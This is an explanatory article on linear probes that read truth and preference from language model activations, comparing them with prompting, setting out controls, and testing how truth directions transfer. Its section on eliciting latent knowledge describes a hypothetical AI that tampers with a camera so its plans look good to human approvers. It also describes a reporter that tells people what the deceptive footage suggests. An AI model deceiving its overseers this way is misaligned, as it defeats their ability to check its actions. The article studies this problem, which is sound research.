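# Linear probes as readouts of what language models know and prefer, and when they beat prompting

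## What a linear probe is, and the ways of asking a model that it is compared with

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the internal state of a neural network. In a language model, the internal state is a long list of numbers that the model computes while predicting the next word. The property might be whether the sentence in the prompt is true. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged.

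The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model. A chat model will answer "Is this sentence true?" in words, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes some form of asking as the most common way to find out what a model has learned. Latent knowledge is information that a researcher can recover from a model's internal state, whether or not the model's answers express it. Probes are interesting mainly when the answers do not express that information.

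### From text to token probabilities

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an output from that token and the ones before it, and adds this output to that position's running vector, called the residual stream. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) writes this step as r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), where Δ(ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ. The value of the residual stream at one layer for one token is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually a thousand or more numbers long.

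After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

This last step is linear. The scores for the tokens YES and NO are each a weighted sum of the final activation, and so is the difference between them, the logit margin. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as m = u·h, where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the matrix. So a model's one-word answer already has the form of a linear probe. An actual probe differs in that a researcher uses labels to fit its weights to one particular question and can attach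 it at any layer.

Saurez and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can be enough, even though the layers are nonlinear, because parts of the model read the residual stream through linear maps. Any feature that passes through such a map must, they argue, lie along directions that stay the same from context to context. In one test they replaced the linear output step of a small arithmetic model with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. They assume that a feature is linearly readable and derive the stable direction from that, so whether truth, for example, is such a feature remains open.

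### Building a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the activations of each layer without letting the probes affect the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

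A layer cannot add information about the picture that its input lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that result by proposing that deeper layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe therefore measures how easy a property is to read, and a failed probe does not prove that the property is absent. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that the fitting procedure can fail too.

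To train a probe on a language model, researchers usually choose a layer and a token position, run a few thousand labelled texts through the model, save the activation from each, and fit the probe's weights. Most use logistic regression, which passes the score w·h + b through a sigmoid to convert it to a number between 0 and 1. It then finds the w and b that make the labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a probe may have thousands of weights and not many more examples.

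A simpler method takes the average activation of the true statements, subtracts the average of the false ones, and uses the result as w. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this as mass-mean probing and found that it identified truth directions better than other linear methods. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares both with a linear support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the classes, and a small neural network, which is not a linear probe.

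### A worked example

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three true statements give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 2), with mean (3, 2). Three false ones give (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is w = (2, 1). A natural threshold lies halfway between the means, at (2, 1.5), where w·h = 5.5, so b = −5.5. The score of a new activation (x, y) is 2x + y − 5.5, and a positive score counts as "true".

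Six statements that played no part in the fitting then give these scores:

| Held-out activation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | true | 2.5 |
| (4, 1) | true | 3.5 |
| (1, 3) | true | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | false | −2.5 |
| (0, 2) | false | −3.5 |
| (3, 0) | false | 0.5 |

Four of the six scores fall on the right side of zero, an accuracy of 67%. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cutoff at zero. Of the nine possible pairs of a true statement and a false one, the true statement scores higher in eight (the exception is a true statement at −0.5 and a false one at 0.5). The AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

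Adding 10 to every score makes the probe classify everything as true, so its accuracy drops to 50%, but its AUC is still 0.89 because the order of the scores has not changed. The same can happen with a model's own logit margin, which may rank true above false quite well even though the model gives the same answer every time. Comparing a probe's AUC with a model's accuracy therefore mixes two different quantities.

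### Choices that move the result

How well a probe works depends heavily on which layer it reads. Villuri and colleagues gave models a set of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), probes at the first four layers reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.60, and by layer 16 they levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the result a little. Villuri and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer using only training data. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, always choose the earliest layer whose gain in AUC over 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's gain. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.88.

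Researchers often probe the end of the prompt, because the activation there can draw on everything before it. Positions in the middle of a model's written reasoning are harder to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* examines the moment just before a model mentions a candidate answer. On two of its task sets, a probe that seemed to read the final answer could well have been reading the candidate the model was about to write. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probe mainly reflected the final answer. High accuracy at one position therefore does not show when the model settled on an answer.

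Held-out examples also have to be distinct from the training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question, because activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. Villuri and colleagues go further, holding out one logical structure at a time and training on the other 29.

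Many probes take contrast pairs as input, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in their final answer. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, give the example "The capital of France is Paris. This statement is true" and the same text ending in "false". They record the activation at the last word of each version. They then subtract the average "true" activation from each "true" activation, and likewise for "false", to remove the effect of the word itself. Taking the difference within each pair cancels out whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic, the style and the mention of Paris. Logistic regression on these differences gives the probability that the "true" version is right. Methods that look for a direction without any labels can also use contrast pairs.

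### Ways of asking

"Prompting" can mean at least six methods, ordered here roughly from least access to the model to most. The simplest is the free-form answer, in which the researcher asks a question, lets the model write, and searches the text for a verdict. This can fail because the search finds no verdict. When Villuri and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses contained neither YES nor NO, and its accuracy was 84.8%. With forced choice, which limits the decoder to the two answer tokens, the same model scored 94.3%.

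Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in front of the question. It needs a few labels but no extra access to the model. Four examples raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 81.9%.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, as a percentage. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tried training models to give this percentage in steps of ten, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and set the format aside.

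The same study introduced P(True). The researchers first had the model answer a question. They then showed it the question again with its answer labelled "Proposed Answer", asked "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to option (A) instead of its written choice. Without worked examples, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was a poor guide to how often answers were right. Worked examples helped, mostly by bringing the probabilities closer to how often answers were right and less by improving the ranking of right answers over wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

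The logit margin requires a little more, the raw scores of two chosen tokens. Both it and P(True) assume that the model decides its verdict at the answer token, which can be false for models that reason in text first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of models as judges, tried to read verdict probabilities from a judge whose output format put the reasoning before the verdict. The judge had already committed to a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token merely copied it. An earlier attempt, which asked for a single letter, also failed because the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, not the other verdicts.

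A probe's apparent advantage depends on which of these methods it is compared with. Villuri and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, half of them valid, so its answers had an AUC of 0.500. On the same trials, its logit margin reached 0.887 and a probe reached 0.964. The probe's AUC was therefore 0.464 higher than that of the written answers, but less than 0.08 higher than that of the margin. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, which is 40 points better than the plain question but only 8 points better than the prompt with four examples. The comparison with the few-shot prompt is also not quite even, because the probe learned from 1,160 labelled trials (with one of 30 structures held out) and the prompt had only four.

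A probe requires the most access of these methods because it needs the model's activations. Outsiders can question a commercial model but usually can't see its activations, so most public comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Maiya and colleagues used four families of open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Conclusions about the largest closed models are therefore mostly extrapolation, except where a developer publishes work on its own systems.

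### What a probe predicts

The labels decide what a probe measures, and researchers use at least four kinds.

Some probes predict whether a statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth* uses sets of true and false statements, whose labels depend on facts about the world and so are the same for every model. If a model never learned a fact, no probe can recover it.

Others predict whether the model's own answer is correct, so the labels change from model to model. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. (They trained the whole model along with the classifier, so this was not strictly a probe.) The AUC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on completing passages from stories. They note that such a classifier might be learning how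 hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows.

Maiya and colleagues' probes predict human judgements of quality, such as which of two chatbot replies a panel of raters preferred. The probes are scored against the raters' judgements, and a probe trained on enough labels can learn to predict those judgements whether or not the model has the same preferences.

The last target is the model's own choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to score how much the model favours each task. The scores measure revealed preference, which is inferred from what the model picks rather than from what it says it likes. A linear regression then predicted the scores from the activation at the marker that closes the user's message, with 4,000 tasks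 for fitting, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Since the labels come from the model's behaviour, the probe can't be more accurate than that behaviour, but it may take less compute than thousands of pairwise questions, or show how the model arrives at a choice.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the interest in truth probes goes back to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. The AI must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage, but people watching the footage can't see it. The problem is how to train the AI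 to report the tampering.

The natural idea is to train a "reporter" on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator reports what the prediction system represents. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it is wrong exactly when the footage deceives people.

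*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that honest systems are unlikely. It also does not cover methods that look inside the model, which is part of the appeal of probes.

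But a probe also learns from labels, and its labels can be ambiguous in a similar way. Mallen and colleagues point out that if a probe is trained only on cases where the model answers correctly, its labels match both the correct answer and what the model is about to say. A high score on more cases of the same kind doesn't show which of the two the probe has learned to predict.

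## Controls for what the probe learned and what the text gives away

A probe can score high, even on new examples, without showing that the model tells true statements from false ones. Because the probe has its own weights, trained on labels, it may learn the task itself from activations that do little more than identify the words. The text may also contain a cue that correlates with the label, such as a "not" in most of the false statements, and the probe may detect only that cue.

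In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high. The answer depends on what a simpler method scores on the same labels and on the best score any method could achieve.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them in new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

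| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorizing random tags. This is a strong argument for linear probes, though the linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that it can memorize them too. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, limiting it to ten directions, its accuracy fell to 64.0% on random tags but only to 97.0% on the real task. Leask and Al Moubayed also warn that linear probes can lack selectivity, and they could rebuild probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten activations without losing task performance.

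There are good objections to selectivity as a measure of probe quality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to penalize a probe for doing so. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although another experiment in the study had suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word is present, so the control score depends on them as well as on the probe.

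Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, which truth probes classify. Giving each statement its own random label leaves the probe nothing that recurs in the test set, so researchers have to assign labels by some feature that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it into another run, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263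 for the other, so they detect more than position.

### Untrained models and shuffled labels

Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the output, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Random layers still mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled words can use that mixture. The gap in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

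Label permutation is a cruder control. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe and repeats this perhaps a thousand times to see how often the probe does as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones. Shuffling within each topic or structure keeps the share of positives in each group fixed, so a probe can't pass by learning that one topic has more true statements than another. Villuri and colleagues shuffled within logical structures and obtained p ≤ 0.001 for their validity probe. That is good evidence that the result isn't due to chance, but it shows very little else, because a probe that learned any real regularity, even a trivial one, would pass.

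### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how many labels a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In their "online" version Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They refit on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

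L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1 | activations),

where K is the number of classes, t₁ the size of the first block and pᵢ the probe fitted to the first i blocks.

Sending 1,000 true/false labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe is useless for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. With a second probe that needs 500 labels to reach that level, it takes 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second had to learn much more from the labels.

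Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a neural-network probe. At the word-vector layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings at that layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks. On a larger part-of-speech set, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7% for a random one, but the tags took 192 and 294 kilobits to send. A second version of the method, which counts the probe's weights directly in the description length, gave similar results.

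### When the text gives the answer away

None of these controls removes a cue in the text that predicts the label. If most false statements contain "not", random labels break the link between "not" and falsehood, so a probe that only detects "not" can still be highly selective. A property correlated with the target would also produce high selectivity, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property.

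The remedy is a surface baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels and splits but given only the text. A simple one uses the length of the answer or the number of words it shares with the question. A stronger one uses a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a vector. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached an AUC of 0.759 and a text encoder 0.642, well below the probe's 0.964. Where models write their own answers, though, ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes. A text encoder is itself a trained language model, so a tie between it and the probe doesn't show that the property is superficial, but it does mean the result is no evidence about the particular model being probed.

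*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the interpretation of a probe's score can depend on a single baseline. One of its tasks is to find lines in Augustine's sermons that are built in parallel with a given line. Small open models scored a mean average precision of 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted, where 1 is perfect, and probes on a model from the same family scored 0.91 to 0.93. But parallel lines tend to be close together in the text, and a baseline that used only the distance between lines scored 0.98. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this cue. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the probes' lead comes from a grasp of rhetoric and how much comes from position.

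Removing a cue is better than measuring it. Villuri and colleagues built some of their foils (false conclusions) from the same words as the true conclusion, for instance by swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about which of them passed its tests. The probe still reached 0.897 on 73 such foils, so it was not just relying on word choice.

A probe that saw only the conclusion, without the premises, reached 0.817. With premises from an unrelated problem it reached 0.828, and with the right ones 0.962. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. How much the conclusion alone revealed depended on the kind of foil. When the foil swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the conclusion alone gave 0.592 and the full input 0.915, but for negated foils the conclusion alone gave 0.933. In a second task, about an ant walking on a grid, every false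 endpoint was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the endpoint alone scored exactly 0.500.

### Does an activation hold anything that the text does not?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the activation. A model computes its activations from the text, and processing cannot add information about a label. If every text also produces a different activation, which is nearly certain for vectors of real numbers, then an observer could in principle recover the text from the activation, so nothing is lost either. With Y for the label, S for the text and h(S) for the activation,

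I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; h(S)) ≥ I(Y; S),

and so the two quantities are equal. The activation holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, whatever the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the model. They also conclude that there is no difference between a probe that reads structure and one that learns the task, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can get.

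The argument also applies to truth. Whether "The capital of France is Paris" is true depends on the sentence and the facts of the world, so an observer who knows every fact can work out the label from the text. By this measure, the activations of a model that never learned any geography contain full information about capitals. The proof is sound, but the measure is of little use for finding out what a model knows.

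Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a quantity that fits the question better. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it carries as much information as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader with ordinary means learns almost nothing from it. They therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear classifiers, and define

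H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that ignore X. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on the activations gets it down to 0.4 bits and the best one on a text encoder's vectors to 0.8, the usable information is 0.6 bits in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, and the layers of a language model may do the same for truth.

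This reply replaces Pimentel and colleagues' definition more than it refutes them, and they had themselves asked for a rigorous account of how easily a probe can extract information. Their results suggest that one is needed. In six of eleven languages, they extracted no more information about parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, than from word vectors that ignore context. In theory BERT's activations can't contain less, and Pimentel and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of learning to extract the information from limited data. The drawback of usable information is that every result depends on V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a property stored in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but low usable information.

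The theory also suggests a better way to use a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's is misleading when they capture different things. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains one probe on the baseline features alone and another on those features together with the activations. The difference between their scores measures only what the activations add. McGovern and colleagues ran both probes on the sermons. Distance alone scored 0.9843, and distance with activations scored 0.9845.

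A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it. To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

### Held-out groups, layers and error bars

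Holding out whole topics or logical structures keeps near-copies of the training examples out of the test set, but a cue that occurs in every group will still appear in both sets. A surface baseline is therefore needed even with held-out groups.

Choosing the layer without using the test data may change the results very little. Villuri and colleagues chose it by a second cross-validation within the training structures. They selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the AUC differed by at most 0.001 from the AUC they got when the test data could influence the choice. The difference could be larger with less data or a less stable best layer.

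Error bars must also account for the groups, because the 1,200 trials came from only 30 structures, and trials that share a structure tend to succeed or fail together. Villuri and colleagues therefore resampled whole structures 2,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 0.950 to 0.976 for the probe's AUC.

### Who has seen the labels

A probe that beats a zero-shot prompt has the advantage of being trained on labels, often thousands of them, while the model was given only a question. From these labels, the probe learns what the researcher means by "valid", how common each answer is and where to put the cutoff. A fair comparison gives the same labels to a method that uses the model's output.

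Few-shot prompting does this only in part, because a prompt has room for few examples, whereas calibration can use all of them. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number, the cutoff on the logit margin, to the 29 structures used to train the probe. This raised the smallest model's accuracy on held-out structures to 81.0% and closed 31 points of the 40-point gap between its plain answers and the probe. Placing the cutoff at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

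Fine-tuning, which uses the labels to adjust the model itself, is the hardest baseline for a probe to match, and Villuri and colleagues do not report a comparison with it. It resembles what Belinkov calls a skyline, a model trained directly on the property to show how high a score could go. If a fine-tuned model matches the probe, the probe has no practical advantage in accuracy, though it may take less compute. A tie would not show whether the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew.

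Researchers also use labels when they choose the probe's layer or the prompt's wording. Someone who tries 30 layers for the probe and one wording for the prompt has tuned only the probe. A sensible comparison gives both methods the same number of labels, including any used to choose the wording, and repeats the test with several different numbers of labels, because a probe that beats prompting with 20 labels is a more interesting finding than one that needs 2,000.

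### From 28 points to 3

Here is how the controls might work together, with invented numbers. A researcher has 1,200 statements, 30 on each of 40 topics, half of them true. A probe classifies 90% correctly and a zero-shot prompt 62%, a lead of 28 points. The researcher then runs the controls:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe, random split, best of 32 layers on the test set | 0.90 |
| Probe, layer chosen inside the training folds | 0.89 |
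| Probe, whole topics held out as well | 0.84 |
| The same probe with labels shuffled within topics | 0.50 |
| The same probe on an untrained network | 0.63 |
| Text encoder, same labels and splits | 0.74 |
| Text encoder and activations together | 0.85 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 0.62 |
| Prompt with eight examples | 0.78 |
| Logit margin, cutoff fitted on the same labels | 0.81 |

The fairest score for the probe is 0.84. That is 11 points above the text encoder, so the activations contain something that the encoder's version of the text does not make usable. But most of that gain is available without a probe, since the logit margin, the best output-based method, reaches 0.81 with the same labels, 3 points below the probe.

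Even that is uncertain. Suppose only the probe is right on 9% of the statements and only the margin is right on 6%, so the probe leads by 3 points. If that lead varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error over 40 topics is 10/√40, or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. Treating the 1,200 statements as independent would narrow the interval to 0.8 to 5.2 points. The researcher can claim that the model's activations carry usable information about truth but, because the wider interval includes zero, can't yet claim that a probe extracts more of it than the model's own output does.

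### Checklist

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Control task | The probe is flexible enough to reach its score on arbitrary labels |
| Untrained network | The network's design and the probe's training explain the score without anything the model learned |
| Description length | The score depends on a very large number of labels or a very complex probe |
| Labels shuffled within groups | The score is chance, or reflects only how common each label is in a group |
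| Text-only classifier with the same labels | The cues that this classifier can read explain the score |
| Foils built from the same words | The probe reacts to which words are present |
| Part of the input removed | The remaining part is enough to give the answer away |
| Whole topics or structures held out | The probe relies on having seen the same topic or structure in training |
| Layer chosen inside the training folds | The score comes from picking a lucky layer |
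| Intervals over groups | The result looks more certain than it is because related items count as independent |
| Same labels for few-shot prompting, calibration or fine-tuning | The probe wins only because it has seen labels |

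## Transfer and intervention tests of truth directions

Holding out whole topics tests a probe on new content in a familiar form. A probe that detects truth should also work when the form changes, for instance when a sentence contains "not" or states a sum instead of a fact. Researchers have tried many such changes since 2023 and found that truth directions generalize less widely than the first results suggested. They have also altered activations while a model runs, to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

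### The problem with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave one of the first demonstrations that a truth classifier can transfer to a new topic, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and saved the activations at five layers between the 16th and the last. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, where its accuracy was high. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not strictly a linear probe.

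The classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, however. It failed on negated statements when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler recount in *Truth is Universal* (2024).

Such a probe might detect how well the words go together instead of whether the statement is true. "Paris is in France" is both true and likely, because "Paris" and "France" often occur in the same sentence, but the false statement "Paris is not in France" also pairs the two words. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth and likelihood match by correlating the truth of each statement with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it.

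| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" | 0.95 |
| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

A probe that detects likely text would seem to detect truth very well on the plain statements but would do worse than guessing on the negated ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The passages were not factual statements, so a probe trained on them could learn likelihood but not truth. It was accurate on the Spanish translations and worse than guessing on sets where false statements tend to be more likely than true ones.

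Probes trained on facts did better. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another (such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") scored over 95% on the Spanish translations. This transfer between topics is impressive, but the translations are also the set on which a likelihood probe does well. The results on negations are more informative, because adding negated city statements to the training set improved the probes mainly on negated translations, where truth and likelihood disagree most.

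Marks and Tegmark also tried few-shot prompting, which was a surprisingly weak baseline even after they tuned the number of examples, sampled several prompts and set the cutoff so that half of the statements counted as true. However, they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so their probes could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable rather than whether it is true.

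The results also depended on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". The 13-billion model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". Only the 70-billion model separated them along a common direction for both kinds of comparison.

### A direction that flips and a direction that does not

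Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. True statements lie on the same side along the general direction, t_G, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, t_P, true statements with "not" lie on the opposite side from true statements without it.

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The account then amounts to

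activation ≈ average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore has weights proportional to t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G has length 2 and t_P has length 1, the result is 3 and the probe ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the lengths are swapped, the result is −3 and the probe ranks the false ones higher. If the lengths are equal, the result is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which would explain why adding negated statements about cities helped.

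In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated Bürger and colleagues' single-layer analysis at every layer. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Their probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the final token.

A probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Reversing its scores for negated statements would have ranked nearly every pair correctly. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

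The relative strength of the two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for only about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a general property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same change in LLaMA-2-13B. The axes separating true from false for plain and negated statements about cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

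A researcher who tests only on plain statements has no reason to avoid layer 6, where the probe is nearly perfect on those statements but gets negations backwards. Mallen and colleagues' rule of taking the earliest layer that scores close to the best would even favour such a layer if applied only to plain statements. It is safer to choose the layer using data that include negations.

### Counting, sums and the effect of a question

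Poulis and colleagues also used nine tasks to make the statements harder to check. The factual tasks all relied on knowing where cities are, so they differed only in the number of steps needed to check a statement.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0, one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | early to middle layers |
| F1, negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | early to middle layers |
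| F2, two facts | "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Germany", joined by "both … and" | early to middle layers |
| F3, counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | early to middle layers |
| F4, counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: …" | late layers |
| F5, two counts over six cities | "Exactly 2 … are in Germany and 1 in Greece: …" | late layers |
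| A1 to A3, one to three operations | 37 + 15 = 52; (37 + 15) − 4 = 48; (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | late layers |

A model can solve F3, which looks like a counting task, by checking whether both cities are in the country. Probes reached an AUC of about 1.0 on F3 and about 0.8 on F4. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list. Nearly all of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three, where the shortcut stops working. Lists of four or five cities made little further difference.

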